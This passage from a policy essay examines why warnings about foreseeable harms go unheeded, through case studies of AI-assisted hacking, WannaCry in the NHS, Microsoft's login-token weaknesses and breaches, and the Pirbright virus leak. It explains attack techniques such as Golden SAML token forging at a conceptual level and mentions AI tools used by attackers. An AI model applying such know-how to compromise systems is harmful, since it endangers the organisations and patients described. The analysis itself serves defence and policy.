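Nobody can act on such a warning by themselves, because AI developers control access to their own models but not to their competitors'. A developer that holds a model back loses sales, while most of the benefit goes to people who run vulnerable software and may never have heard of the model.

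Software makers can write patches but usually cannot make anyone install them, and they eventually stop supporting old versions. PHP's developers made limited emergency fixes for some unsupported versions, as far back as 7.4, but the flaws went back to 5.4, so anyone using a version older than 7.4 had to upgrade or go offline.

The organisations that run the software have to install the patch, and they have reasons to delay. Michael Daniel, a former White House cybersecurity coordinator, told AFP (Khaleej Times, *Tech debt coming due*, 2026) that companies keep old software for as long as possible because the security risk does not appear in their accounts. They also test patches thoroughly for fear of breaking something. Daniel compares a 1% risk of breaking something with an attack that could cost $50 million. Suppose, for illustration, that a breakdown would cost $1 million and that testing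 would prevent it. Testing then saves $10,000 on average, so patching at once is better if the delay adds more than a 0.02% chance of such an attack.

That calculation applies to a flaw that attackers are likely to use. Daniel says attackers have historically exploited only 5% or 6% of vulnerabilities, and that many of the flaws AI tools report are either not real or in software that nobody can reach from the internet. A small organisation that receives hundreds of patches may not be able to tell which one is urgent. He advises such organisations to accept their suppliers' updates as fast as they can.

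Governments can order their own agencies to patch and can warn everyone else. In its alert, the FBI "encourages" organisations to follow its advice. More than 100 signatories, including OpenAI and Anthropic, warned in an open letter of a "limited window" to prepare (CBS News' *OpenAI, Anthropic, tech leaders warn of "limited window"*). But the people who need to act are spread across thousands of organisations.

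If a remedy needs four parties to act, and each has an independent 80% chance of acting in time, the chance that all four do is 41%. Each party also has less reason to hurry if it expects another to be late. In 2018, Brundage and colleagues noted part of this problem, which is that the victims of weak security often can't improve it themselves. They suggested that regulation might be needed, but did not make this one of their four main recommendations.

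The PHP response shows that the parties can cooperate when they are warned about a particular flaw and somebody organises the work. No single organisation has an obvious reason to take charge after a forecast that open-weight models will be better at hacking by the end of the year, because the forecast is not about any particular flaw.

### Help for defenders and for skilled attackers

A common reply is that AI helps defenders at least as much as attackers. It helped find the PHP flaws and test the patches, and Anthropic used Claude to analyse the 2025 campaign. OpenAI has committed $1 billion in subsidised access to its security tools for organisations with few resources, though it also has a commercial interest in the tools being adopted. Daniel expects "a pretty chaotic period" followed by safer software, because developers will be able to remove flaws before release.

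He is probably right about new software, but the benefit will reach old systems unevenly. A defender with an excellent AI model still needs permission to take a hospital's booking system offline, while an attacker needs none and can ignore well-protected machines. Even owners who patched PHP immediately were not finished, because two days later its developers announced a related flaw in the fully patched versions. Protection like Cloudflare's is more promising, since one company can defend many websites without waiting for each owner to act.

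Another reply is that skilled attackers gain little from AI. GTG-1002 relied overwhelmingly on standard, freely available tools, and Beaumont thought "existing detections will work for open source tooling, most likely" (Digitpatrox's *Anthropic claims of Claude AI-automated cyberattacks met with doubt*). If so, organisations should mostly do faster what their security staff already advised.

This is a good argument against panic about any single attack, but it doesn't address the point about labour. A skilled group that delegates most of its work to AI can pursue more targets at once, even if each attack is ordinary. Unskilled attackers gain more, and the FBI's alert is mainly about them. The argument also seems to be becoming less true for experts, since AI helped researchers exploit PHP flaws that people had set aside as too difficult two years earlier.

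## WannaCry and the National Health Service, 2017

Getting thousands of organisations to install a patch was difficult long before attackers had AI to help them. On 14 March 2017, Microsoft released a free patch for a flaw in Windows. On 14 April, a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published a stolen hacking tool, built by the US National Security Agency (NSA), that used the flaw. On 12 May, WannaCry, a program that exploited the same flaw, began locking computers and demanding payment to unlock them. The UK National Audit Office's *Investigation* (2017) put the total at more than 200,000 computers in at least 100 countries, including many in England's National Health Service (NHS). Hospitals had 59 days to install the patch before the attack, and for the last 28 of them anyone could download the tool.

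### How the worm spread and stopped

WannaCry was a worm, a program that copies itself from one computer to another. It used a flaw in the Windows file-sharing service, which lets staff open documents stored on a colleague's machine. A specially written message to this service could make the receiving computer run the sender's commands. An infected machine looked for others that accepted such messages and used the flaw to install a copy of the worm on each one. Each copy encrypted the files on its new machine and spread in the same way.

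Officials first suspected a malicious email. William Smart, the chief information officer for health and social care in England, concluded in *Lessons learned review of the WannaCry Ransomware Cyber Attack* (2018) that the worm probably got in through a file-sharing connection left open to the internet, which didn't require anyone to click on anything. The worm could also travel over N3, the private network that linked NHS sites. In some hospitals every machine could reach every other, so one infection could spread to the whole building.

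Before locking a computer, WannaCry tried to contact a particular web address, and it stopped if it got a reply. The address didn't exist until a security researcher registered it that evening. After that, the worm did no damage on newly infected machines that could reach the address. But those machines still had the flaw, and someone could have released a version without this "kill switch". Parliament's Public Accounts Committee later called the NHS lucky, because the attack came on a Friday afternoon in the summer and the researcher found the kill switch quickly (WiredGov's *Faster action needed on lessons of WannaCry attack* (2018)).

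### Appointments, patients and costs

The National Audit Office found that WannaCry disrupted at least 80 of England's 236 NHS trusts, the bodies that run hospitals, ambulances and community services. It locked devices at 34 of them. The other 46 did not report an infection, but many shut down email and other systems as a precaution because central advice had not reached them in time, and some lost access to records they shared with an infected trust. The worm also infected 595 family doctors' practices, about 8% of the total, and eight other NHS organisations. Five hospitals had to send some emergency patients elsewhere.

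NHS England, which led the response, identified 6,912 cancelled appointments. It estimated a total of about 19,494 by adding the usual number of follow-up appointments. At least 139 patients with possible cancer had an urgent appointment cancelled. Trusts reported no harm to patients, but this is weak evidence that there was none, because a doctor who finds a tumour late may not connect the delay with a computer failure months earlier.

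No NHS organisation paid the ransom. The Department of Health and Social Care's *Securing cyber resilience in health and care* (2018) estimated the cost at £92 million, made up of £19 million in lost patient care and £73 million in IT work. The first figure assumes that the attack disrupted 1% of care for a week. The second is less reliable because almost all of it is for repairs in the following weeks, and the department had only a few anecdotal reports of what those cost. Officials had told Parliament that collecting exact figures would burden hospitals for little benefit. Sir Amyas Morse, the head of the National Audit Office, replied that a cost estimate would help Parliament hold them to account.

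### The warnings

The health department had known about the general danger for years. In 2014 it and the Cabinet Office told trusts in writing that they needed "robust plans" to stop using Windows XP, which Microsoft was ceasing to support. In July 2016 two official reviews warned that cyber attacks could cut doctors off from patient records. The department was already working on security, but it did not publish its formal response to the reviews until July 2017, two months after WannaCry.

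Two of the trusts that WannaCry infected in May 2017 had already been attacked. Ransomware forced Northern Lincolnshire and Goole to cancel 2,800 appointments in October 2016, and a different attack hit Barts in London the following January.

The specific warning came from NHS Digital, which ran the health service's national computer systems. It sent trusts alerts about the patch on 17 March and 28 April, according to the National Audit Office. Smart dates them to 16 March and 25 April, and adds that the second followed intelligence from the telecoms company BT about a specific threat. By either account, the first alert came at least eight weeks before the attack and the second at least two weeks before. The alerts covered the flaw and the remedy, so the failure was foreseeable in the strong sense.

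Trusts also had many other alerts to deal with. NHS Digital issued 39 between March and May, about three a week, and a small IT department could not have treated every one as an emergency. This partly excuses a trust that was slow to respond in March, but it is a weaker excuse for a slow response to the second alert, which repeated an earlier instruction and followed a report of a real threat.

In the Public Accounts Committee's *Oral evidence* (2018), Rob Shaw, NHS Digital's deputy chief executive, wrongly called WannaCry a "zero-day attack". The patch had been available for almost two months. He also said that more than two thirds of trusts had either patched or had firewalls that protected them, which shows that the precautions were practical for most of the health service.

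NHS Digital had also offered trusts a voluntary security inspection. It had inspected 88 trusts by the time of the attack and 200 by February 2018, and none had passed. Shaw said that the standard was high and that some trusts had failed only on patching. The overall results showed that the problem was widespread, but not which trusts were in the most danger. The detailed findings could have shown this, and a trust that failed on patching in 2016 was an obvious one to call in April 2017.

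### Why hospitals had not patched

Old software accounts for only a small part of the damage, although it is often blamed. Only about 5% of NHS devices still ran Windows XP, for which Microsoft did not release a patch until after the attack. Most infected machines ran Windows 7, so their owners could have installed the March patch.

More than half of local NHS organisations told Smart that they had not patched systems when they should have, because they worried about interrupting clinical services. An update can require a restart or stop another program from working. Smart had previously run IT at the Royal Free, a London hospital trust with more than 10,000 computers and other devices. He told Parliament that staff there continually weighed the risk of not updating against the risk to patients from an update that went wrong. A manager who delays a patch usually sees no consequences, but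 staff will complain within minutes if an update breaks the system that displays X-rays.

MRI scanners and blood-testing machines often had Windows XP built in, and only the manufacturer could update them. NHS England and NHS Digital said that manufacturers' support was often poor. Trusts could have disconnected these machines from the network, but staff might then have had to carry results by hand. WannaCry infected 1,220 pieces of diagnostic equipment, or 1% of the total.

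Money was also short. The department had originally set aside £50 million specifically for cyber security, or 1.2% of the £4.2 billion it had allocated to national IT programmes for 2015 to 2020. Local trusts had to pay for most of their own protection. The department's £92 million estimate is about £1.15 million for each disrupted trust. If a trust expected such an attack once in 20 years (an invented figure), preventing it would be worth about £57,500 a year, or less than £6 per device at a trust the size of the Royal Free. A large trust would lose more than the average, and the calculation leaves out distress to patients and the burden on neighbouring hospitals, but the low figure may help explain why a finance director might have preferred to spend the money on nurses.

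These reasons explain the delay in patching better than they explain the infections. The National Audit Office found that trusts could have protected themselves by managing their firewalls, whether or not they had patched. A firewall can block file-sharing messages from outside without anyone restarting a clinical computer. Changing its settings could have interrupted some legitimate sharing between hospitals, but it would have avoided most of the danger that made managers reluctant to patch.

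Sir Chris Wormald, the health department's top civil servant, told Parliament that the less affected trusts seemed to be those whose boards took a wider interest in security. The National Audit Office found no clear relationship between infection and the quality of a trust's leadership. Inspectors had rated leadership inadequate at 12% of the infected trusts, against 7% of other NHS organisations, but the 12% was only four trusts. The inspectors also hadn't focused on cyber security, so their ratings are a poor test of Wormald's claim. Size and luck mattered. About two thirds of the infected trusts employed more staff than the median trust, and 29 of the 34 were in two regions that NHS England thinks the worm reached early, before the researcher activated the kill switch.

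### Advice without the power to compel

NHS Digital understood the danger and could send alerts, but it could not order trusts to act on them. Smart notes that it had "advised not instructed" trusts to install the patch. The Care Quality Commission and NHS Improvement could order trusts to improve, but neither was mainly concerned with computers.

The health department also had no formal way to check whether trusts had followed an alert. NHS Digital later found that trusts with good security mostly followed its advice, while vulnerable ones did not. More advice would therefore have helped mainly the trusts that already had good security. Trusts also tended to overestimate how ready they were.

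The department could have required trusts to report whether they had patched, while leaving the decision to patch to them. There is a reasonable argument for leaving that decision to hospitals. Local staff know better than an official in Leeds or London which machine runs the intensive care unit and which patch broke it last time, and an order to patch everything within a week could have harmed patients. With a reporting requirement, trusts that hadn't patched would at least have had to explain their plans, and officials would have known where to send help.

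Once the emergency began, such a check took hours to set up. On 12 May, NHS England and NHS Digital told trusts to confirm by midnight that they had installed the patch or were repairing the damage. By Sunday evening, almost 3,500 family doctors' practices had patched their computers. Staff worked very long hours, and the work was much easier than in a hospital because most of the practices were closed for the weekend. Still, a simpler version of the check, with a two-week deadline, would have been possible in March.

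### The NSA's secret

The worm's creators used a tool that the NSA had made for spying. An intelligence agency that finds a flaw in widely used software can tell the maker, who then releases a patch, or keep the flaw secret and use it to enter foreign computers. Keeping it secret can yield information about terrorists or hostile governments that the agency could not get otherwise. Disclosure destroys most of that value, because targets install patches too. An official quoted in FCW's *White House goes public with bug disclosure policy* (2017) said that the government had already "given up some really exquisite capabilities" through disclosure.

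The case for keeping a flaw secret depends on nobody else obtaining it. Another country's hackers may discover it independently, or someone may steal the tool that exploits it. The owner of a stolen tool, like the developer of an open-weight model, cannot recall it once it is public, and the people harmed are not the ones who decided to keep the flaw secret. The Shadow Brokers leaked a collection of NSA tools (Dark Reading's *White House Releases New Charter for Using, Disclosing Security Vulnerabilities* (2017)). An agency that reviews each flaw separately may decide that each is safe to keep without considering that one theft can release them all.

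American officials weigh these arguments in the Vulnerabilities Equities Process, which the Obama administration set up. On 15 November 2017, six months after WannaCry, the Trump administration published the process's charter, partly in response to criticism that withheld flaws had led to major attacks (Inside Privacy's *White House Releases Vulnerability Equities Policy and Processes*). The White House's *Vulnerabilities Equities Policy and Process for the United States Government* states that the main aim is to put the public's interest in cyber security first, through disclosure. A board decides whether to disclose each newly discovered flaw. Its members come from the intelligence agencies and departments with other interests, such as Commerce and Homeland Security. If they vote for disclosure, the government tells the software maker within seven business days when possible, according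 to EPIC's *White House Vulnerability Review Charter Provides Process for Disclosing Tech Flaws* (2017).

The board that decides whether to disclose a flaw includes people who can speak for hospitals and businesses, which is better than leaving the decision to intelligence agencies. But the NSA runs the board's secretariat, and the agency that wants to use a flaw is likely to know the most about its value. That agency is also likely to judge how well it can guard the tool. Outsiders can't check either judgement, although the charter requires an annual public report on the board's decisions.

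It is unclear how much the NSA's secrecy contributed to the damage in England. Microsoft released a patch a month before the leak, which suggests that somebody had warned the company, and hospitals could have fixed the flaw from then on. A capable attacker could also have studied the patch and built a similar tool without the leak, which AI now makes easier. But the leak gave everyone a working tool, and the worm followed within a month. Had the NSA told Microsoft when it first found the flaw, slow hospitals would have had longer to install the patch. The NSA could therefore have reduced the damage, even though the hospitals could also have done so by installing the patch sooner.

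### What changed afterwards

The department gained much of the authority it had lacked. Before the attack, NHS England had put security standards into the standard NHS contract for 2017–18. From September 2017 the Care Quality Commission considered data security when it judged whether a trust was well led. Trusts now had 48 hours to confirm that they had a plan for acting on a serious alert. From May 2018 new regulations gave the department greater powers over trusts that did too little to secure their systems.

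The department also invested £61 million in local systems in 2017–18 and planned to bring national spending to more than £250 million by 2021. By its own estimate of WannaCry's cost, the national spending would pay for itself if it prevented three similar attacks. The share of devices running Windows XP, which had already dropped from 18% to about 5% before the attack, fell to 1.8% by January 2018. But in April 2018 the Public Accounts Committee complained that officials had still not agreed plans for carrying out the 22 recommendations in Smart's review (Public Finance's *NHS ‘lucky’ WannaCry attack happened on a Friday in summer*).

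Officials told Parliament that two later attacks in 2017, NotPetya and Bad Rabbit, had exploited the same weaknesses without affecting the NHS. Shaw credited the repairs made after WannaCry. The repairs probably helped, but NotPetya was not a hard test of them, because it first spread through Ukrainian tax software that English hospitals had little reason to use. An organisation that has just been harmed by a flaw is also unusually likely to have fixed it.

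In June 2024 criminals attacked Synnovis, a company that analyses blood tests for London hospitals. Two hospital trusts had to postpone more than 10,000 outpatient appointments, about half the estimated total for all of England during WannaCry. Patching every computer the trusts owned would not have prevented this disruption, because the attack was on a supplier.

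## Microsoft's login systems: warnings from 2017 and the breaches of 2020 and 2023

In 2017 Andrew Harris, a security specialist at Microsoft, told colleagues that an intruder could abuse the company's login software to enter customers' cloud accounts almost unnoticed. By his account, Microsoft chose not to warn its customers, partly because a warning might cost it sales. Many customers had no chance to decide how to respond, unlike the NHS trusts, which were alerted to the flaw before WannaCry and could choose whether to install the patch. Russian hackers used the technique Harris had described in a campaign that became public in December 2020. In 2023, hackers linked to China exploited a different weakness to read the email of senior American officials.

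### Tokens and signing keys

When an employee logs in, a login server checks her password and issues a token, a digital pass that contains her identity and permissions. The server signs the token with a long secret number called a signing key. Her email service and other programs check the signature and accept any token with a valid one, so she only has to log in once.

Someone who copies the signing key can forge login tokens in anyone's name, and every connected service will accept them. Reiner (2017) explained in *Golden SAML* why such an intruder is hard to keep out. Changing an employee's password doesn't help, because the intruder never uses it. Requiring a second proof of identity, such as a code sent to a phone, doesn't help either, because the services assume that the login server has already done those checks. The intruder can also forge the tokens on any computer. Replacing the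 key stops the forgeries, but the software did not do this automatically, and the owner may have no reason to suspect that the key was stolen.

In the 2020 campaign, the hackers copied keys that customers kept on their own servers, so each key opened only one organisation's accounts. The hackers behind the 2023 breach had a key that belonged to Microsoft, which could open accounts at many organisations.

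### Harris's warnings

Harris told his story to the American news organisation ProPublica, which published it in 2024. In 2016 he was investigating a break-in at a large technology company. The attackers had reached the company's cloud data and left little evidence. After months of work he traced the danger to Active Directory Federation Services (AD FS), a Microsoft program that customers ran on their own servers to give staff a single login. An intruder who got onto that server could copy the signing key and use it to get into the customer's cloud accounts.

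He reported this to the Microsoft Security Response Center, which decides which reported weaknesses the company needs to fix. The centre declined to act, arguing that an attacker would first have to break into the customer's own server, and that this was the "security boundary" that mattered. Former employees told ProPublica that the term had no formal definition at the time. They also said the centre received hundreds or even thousands of reports a month and never had enough staff, so some of them had learned to look for reasons to close a case.

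The centre's argument had some merit, since anyone who controls a company's login server can already do a lot of damage. But Microsoft was selling the cloud as a safer place for data than customers' own servers, and Harris had found that for AD FS users it was only as safe as those servers.

Harris then went to the team that managed the login products. He accepted that a permanent fix would take time and suggested that Microsoft tell customers to turn off "seamless" single sign-on, the feature that let one login cover both their own servers and the cloud. According to Harris, everyone agreed that the problem was serious, but the product manager, Mark Morowczynski, objected that an announcement would alert attackers. Morowczynski also objected that federal employees had to log in with smart cards, which they could not use to reach cloud services without the feature. The disruption could therefore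 alienate the government just as Microsoft was hoping to win a multibillion-dollar Pentagon contract. His other objection was that requiring a second login would remove an advantage over Okta, a competitor whose users already had to sign on twice. Harris recalls Morowczynski calling the refusal "a business decision, not a technical one".

Customers would have borne some of these costs too. If a million employees each spent ten extra seconds logging in on 220 days a year (these figures are invented), they would lose about 611,000 hours, or $31 million at $50 an hour. A customer could reasonably have decided that preventing an attack nobody had yet seen was not worth this cost, but only if it knew about the weakness. Harris told Matthew Fraser, a senior IT official at the New York Police Department, about it in a private meeting, and the department switched the feature off. Fraser confirmed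 the meeting to ProPublica.

### Public research and the SolarWinds campaign

On 21 November 2017, Reiner's employer, the security company CyberArk, published his description of the technique and a program that carried it out, which removed most of the reason to worry about alerting attackers. Harris went back to the response centre, the product team and more senior managers, and says he got the same answers. In March 2019, two researchers from another security company, Mandiant, demonstrated an attack on AD FS at a conference in Germany and released their tools. Mandiant says it told Microsoft beforehand. Harris left Microsoft in August 2020 and says he raised the matter again in his exit interview.

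By then a Russian state-sponsored group was already at work. Starting in 2019, it hid malicious code in updates from SolarWinds, a Texas company that makes network management software. This gave it access to the networks of organisations that installed the updates. In some of these networks, the group then forged login tokens and took data from the cloud. ProPublica reports that it used the weakness to attack the National Institutes of Health and the agency that maintains America's nuclear weapons, and to get into dozens of email accounts at the Treasury.

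CyberArk's publication came at least 13 months before the campaign began, which was much more time than it takes to switch off a feature. Harris, like the OpenAI employees who emailed their executives, had reached people with the authority to act, so the response stopped because those people decided not to act.

His remedy would have prevented only part of the harm. It would not have stopped the hackers from entering customers' networks, and nearly a third of the victims had never used SolarWinds software. Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, told the Senate that the hackers had forged tokens in 15% (nine) of the 60 cases the company had identified by then, and acknowledged that there were other victims. A count of cases also doesn't measure how serious each breach was, since a nuclear weapons agency counts the same as a small business.

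Immediately after the attack became known, Microsoft advised customers to turn off seamless single sign-on, as Harris had proposed three years earlier, so the remedy was evidently practical. It may not have been worth the disruption in 2017, when nobody had publicly documented such an attack, but once anyone could download the tools, there was a strong case for telling customers about it. Microsoft began offering a permanent alternative in 2022.

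### Microsoft's reply

Smith assured Congress that the hackers had not exploited a vulnerability in any Microsoft product or service. Reiner had written that the technique did not depend on a vulnerability in AD FS, which partly supports Smith's claim. AD FS worked as designed, and an intruder who took over the right account could export the key.

Microsoft told ProPublica that its assessment had gone through several reviews and "was aligned with the industry consensus". The claim about consensus is also at least partly true. Before publishing the technique, CyberArk described it in a private chat group of about ten security researchers from various companies. CyberArk's Lavi Lazarovitz recalls that they were dismissive and wondered why it mattered. CyberArk used Reiner's post to advertise a product that would help protect the keys.

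But Microsoft could have told customers about the weakness without calling it a vulnerability, by publishing advice that described the risk, the precaution and its inconvenience. Smith instead told the senators about steps customers could have taken to protect themselves, including buying two of Microsoft's security products.

Smith also wrote to the Senate that Microsoft's specialists had first learned of the technique from the 2017 publication. This conflicts with Harris's account that he had reported it earlier. Microsoft did not dispute ProPublica's findings.

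### The 2023 email intrusion

In May and June 2023, a group that Microsoft calls Storm-0558 read email at 22 organisations and in 503 related personal accounts, without needing AD FS. The victims included the US commerce secretary, Gina Raimondo, and the ambassador to China, Nicholas Burns. The group downloaded about 60,000 emails from the State Department alone, shortly before the secretary of state travelled to Beijing. Most of what is known about the breach comes from the *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024) by the Cyber Safety Review Board, a since-disbanded US government body that investigated major cyber incidents.

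Storm-0558 forged its tokens with a signing key that Microsoft had created in 2016 for consumer accounts. Microsoft had planned to retire the key in March 2021, but it still worked 26 months later. Staff replaced keys in the old consumer system by hand, and Microsoft stopped replacing them in 2021 after a large outage linked to one of these replacements. The company had already automated the process for business customers but not for consumer accounts, and nothing alerted staff that a key was getting old.

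The hackers' key was meant only for consumer accounts, but a separate flaw in how Microsoft's email service checked tokens meant it could also open a government department's mailbox. Together, the two let the hackers enter almost any account on the service, anywhere in the world.

The State Department discovered the intrusion about a month after it began. Its security staff had written a rule, nicknamed "Big Yellow Taxi", that compared mailbox access with the usual pattern, and on 16 June the rule raised several alerts. The activity could have been normal, and the rule had produced false alarms before, but the staff investigated anyway and contacted Microsoft the same day.

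The rule depended on a log of mailbox access that Microsoft supplied only with a premium licence. Few if any of the other victims had bought it. On 23 June Microsoft told the Commerce Department that the department was also a victim, and switched on the extra logging. Microsoft had not collected the earlier records because Commerce had not been paying for them, so Commerce could not fully reconstruct what the hackers had taken. Organisations with the licence also had to analyse the log, which few did in detail. The State Department had three years' experience of doing so.

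Some victims also did not recognise Microsoft's warnings as genuine. Congressman Don Bacon thought an email telling him to change his password looked fraudulent. He changed it without using the link in the email, and learned from the FBI a month later that someone had been reading his mail.

### What Microsoft could have known

The board concluded that the intrusion was "preventable and should never have occurred". It listed several controls that would have blocked the attack or revealed it, such as automatic replacement of keys. The board's comparison with other cloud companies is less open to hindsight bias than this list, because those companies had made their decisions before 2023. In 2009 a group that researchers have since linked to Storm-0558 broke into Google and more than 20 other companies. Google then automated the replacement of keys and rebuilt its login system so that, where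 possible, it records every token it issues and can recognise one it did not issue. Amazon and Oracle limit their customers' keys in ways that make this kind of forgery harder. The precautions were therefore practical for at least some of Microsoft's competitors.

Microsoft's plan to retire the key shows that somebody thought it should not stay in use indefinitely. It was foreseeable that a theft would expose consumer email, but access to government email was harder to foresee because it depended on a previously unknown flaw. The Cyber Safety Review Board describes the company repeatedly postponing a repair, and does not describe it rejecting an employee's warning.

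Microsoft could not tell the board how or when the hackers had stolen the key, although it had examined 46 possible explanations. In September 2023 it announced that the key had probably leaked through a crash dump, a copy of a computer's memory saved when a program fails. It soon realised that it had found no crash dump containing the key, but it did not correct the announcement until March 2024, after the board had repeatedly asked about it. Microsoft told the board that the errors were "not material". The board was right to disagree, because for six months customers had reason to believe that Microsoft had found and fixed the leak.

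### How far the evidence shows that sales came first

The evidence about Microsoft's motives in 2017 comes mainly from Harris. He now works for CrowdStrike, which competes with Microsoft, and he admits that his pride was hurt when CyberArk got credit for a technique he had already found. Morowczynski and his director did not return ProPublica's calls. Three people who worked with Harris remember him complaining about the product team at the time, so he is unlikely to have invented the dispute after the attack. But they learned the team's position from him, and only Harris reports the remarks about the Pentagon contract and Okta.

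Other former employees broadly support Harris's account. Nick DiCola, Harris's former boss, said that the race to dominate the cloud market drove the product teams' decisions. Nate Warfield, who worked at the response centre, said that people were promoted for launching new cloud features, not for fixing security bugs. Microsoft did not dispute the details of Harris's account, which is some evidence for it, because the company could have asked the managers he named for their version.

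Still, Microsoft might have made the same decision without any contract at stake. Researchers at other companies also thought the technique was unimportant. There were both technical and commercial arguments for doing nothing, so it is hard to tell how much each influenced the decision, perhaps even for the people who made it.

The board's evidence on the 2023 breach is much firmer, because it interviewed 20 organisations and Microsoft cooperated fully. The board found a corporate culture that "deprioritized both enterprise security investments and rigorous risk management". Shostack + Friends Blog's *CSRB Report on Microsoft* calls the report a well-earned rebuke and says the board gave the company the benefit of the doubt. But the board did not show that anyone left the old key in place to win a sale. Microsoft stopped replacing keys after an outage, and a manager who only wanted to keep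 customers' email running could have made the same choice. The clearest conflict between revenue and security was the extra charge for logs, which delayed discovery of the intrusion but did not cause it.

Both breaches fit the explanation that Microsoft put its engineers to work on new products and left old login systems for later. There is good evidence that it put sales before security in this way. The stronger claim, that managers knowingly left customers exposed to protect a particular contract, is plausible but depends on one man's memory of a few conversations.

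### Reforms since 2023

Microsoft announced its Secure Future Initiative in November 2023. After the board's report, the chief executive, Satya Nadella, told employees that if they had to choose between security and another priority, they should "do security". Bill Gates had given staff nearly the same instruction in 2002. Former employees told ProPublica that Gates's instruction worked at first but that its influence then faded.

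Microsoft's *Securing our future* (2025) reports that this time the company has put the equivalent of 34,000 engineers working full-time for 11 months into the work. Thurrott is sceptical in *Microsoft Delivers an SFI Progress Report*, because Microsoft halted development of its main software in 2002 to concentrate on security and did not do so this time. The board had recommended that Microsoft consider giving new features a lower priority until security had substantially improved.

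The results are mixed. According to Microsoft's *July 2026 SFI progress report* (2026), three objectives had reached their target, three were nearly complete and twelve had made significant progress. The initiative had 28 objectives in April 2025, according to THE Journal's *Microsoft Announces Host of Security Advancements* (2025). If it still has 28, the other ten are in none of these groups.

Microsoft's *Securing our future* (2026) reports that phishing-resistant login now protects 99.97% of the company's user and device combinations. It also reports that Microsoft has shut down 1.4 million unused apps and, in one year, added more than 100 new ways to detect attacks. These are real precautions, and removing forgotten apps is the kind of maintenance that Microsoft neglected with the 2016 key. But all the figures are Microsoft's own, and they measure work done rather than break-ins prevented.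 Joyce (2024), in *Cyber Safety Review Board*, is a more independent source, since he sat on the board that criticised the company. He wrote that he had seen significant effort to improve basic security, but that was in April 2024, before most of this work.

A better test would be whether Microsoft now discovers intrusions before its customers do, and how it treats employees who report weaknesses in profitable products. EchoLeak, a Copilot flaw from 2025, offers a little evidence of how the company responds to outside warnings. Microsoft accepted the report and fixed the flaw, but took five months.

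Microsoft has also tied executives' pay to security, first using it as a measure in the fiscal year that ended in June 2025 (GeekWire, 2025). The amount at stake is small. According to Fintool, financial results decided 70% of Nadella's annual cash bonus. The other 30% depended on three areas, including security, and Microsoft scored the three together at about 152% of target. If they counted equally, security earned him about $1.1 million, or 1.2% of his total pay of $96.4 million (Multiplayer.it, *Il calo di Xbox frena il compenso di Satya Nadella*).

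His total pay fell to $90.6 million the following year, and Multiplayer.it attributes the shortfall in his bonus to weak revenue from the Xbox games business. A measure worth about 1% of an executive's pay may still show staff what the company values, but it would hardly outweigh a multibillion-dollar contract. For a product manager in Morowczynski's position, the rules for promotion probably matter more than the chief executive's bonus. Microsoft says it is strengthening its security expectations for employees.

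## The foot-and-mouth virus leak at Pirbright, 2007

At Pirbright, a laboratory site in Surrey, several organisations had to agree before anyone could replace some old drains, whereas Microsoft could have acted on Andrew Harris's warning by itself. The organisations exchanged letters about the drains for four years. On 3 August 2007, tests confirmed foot-and-mouth disease in cattle on a farm about 4.5 kilometres away. The virus almost certainly came from the site, most likely through the drains.

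Foot-and-mouth disease causes painful blisters in cattle, sheep, pigs and goats, and an infected animal can pass it on before anyone notices it is ill. An epidemic in 2001 cost Britain around £8 billion. The 2007 outbreak was much smaller. *Foot and Mouth Disease 2007* (Anderson, 2008) records eight infected premises in Surrey and Berkshire and 2,160 slaughtered animals. The government declared the disease over on 8 September, but a farmer reported another suspected case three days later, and the last export restrictions stayed in force until 31 December.

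Most of the farmers who lost money never had a sick animal. The government stopped livestock movements across Great Britain, which hurt Scottish and Welsh sheep farmers just as they were bringing their flocks down from the hills to sell. It offered £12.5 million in support to farmers in England alone.

### Two laboratories and one drain

The Biotechnology and Biological Sciences Research Council (BBSRC), a public funding body, owned the site and leased it to the Institute for Animal Health, a public research institute. The institute rented part of it to Merial, a private company that made vaccines. The institute and Merial were the only organisations in the country licensed to work with live foot-and-mouth virus. The institute's scientists handled small amounts in safety cabinets, while Merial grew the virus in batches of 6,000 litres.

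The laboratories had several layers of protection to keep the virus inside. Air pressure was lower inside than outside, so air leaked inwards, and outgoing air passed through two fine filters. Staff showered before leaving and then had to keep away from farm animals for several days.

Liquid waste went through two treatments. Each laboratory first added a disinfectant such as citric acid. The waste then ran through underground pipes to a shared plant, which mixed it with caustic soda, held it for 24 hours and released it into the sewer. Citric acid does not reliably kill every virus particle, so the Department for Environment, Food and Rural Affairs (Defra), which licensed both laboratories, counted the pipes as part of the containment. Any waste that leaked from the pipes would miss the caustic soda treatment.

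Merial first treated its waste with citric acid, but nobody had tested how well the acid worked on the sludge left over when the company separated virus from the cells it had grown in. Perhaps 10% of the virus stayed in that sludge. Spratt (2007) calculated in *Independent Review of the safety of UK facilities handling foot-and-mouth disease virus* that even if the acid destroyed 99.99% of this virus, the two batches Merial made that July would have sent a billion infectious units into the drains. A dose of about 12.5 units is enough to infect half the cattle that inhale it. Most of the billion units would have gone on to be treated with caustic soda, but only a very small fraction had to escape to infect cattle.

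### The probable route to the farm

The Health and Safety Executive (HSE), Britain's workplace safety regulator, had the pipes surveyed after the outbreak. The surveyors found badly aligned joints, tree roots, corrosion and places where water got in. These defects would not have caused much concern in an ordinary drain, but this one was supposed to contain a dangerous virus, and its defects meant that live virus could probably reach the soil.

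Heavy rain on 20 July may then have raised virus to the surface, or waste may have overflowed from a manhole. Builders working on a £121 million redevelopment of the site were driving lorries and diggers over the same ground. Some lorries carried uncovered soil along the lane the farmer used to reach his cattle. HSE considered muddy construction vehicles the "most likely" route, according to the trade magazine Building, and criticised the site for keeping incomplete records of who and what came and went.

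The dates only just fit this explanation. The lorries used the lane on 20 and 25 July. Merial released the sludge from its first batch on 22 and 23 July, so only the lorries of 25 July could have picked up virus from it. Experts dated the earliest blisters to 26 July, one day later. The disease can appear within 24 hours but more often takes three to five days. The lorries of 20 July could instead have picked up virus from waste that Merial released while cleaning its tanks, since it had processed the first batch the day before. The dating of the blisters could also be wrong by a few days.

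### Proof and probability

The link to Pirbright is almost certain. The strain had been in laboratories for decades and was not known to circulate in nature, and both organisations were using it in July. Defra's *FOOT AND MOUTH, Surrey, UK* (2007) called the link proven "beyond reasonable doubt". A later genetic study, *Transmission pathways of foot-and-mouth disease virus in the United Kingdom in 2007*, also traced the outbreak to this strain.

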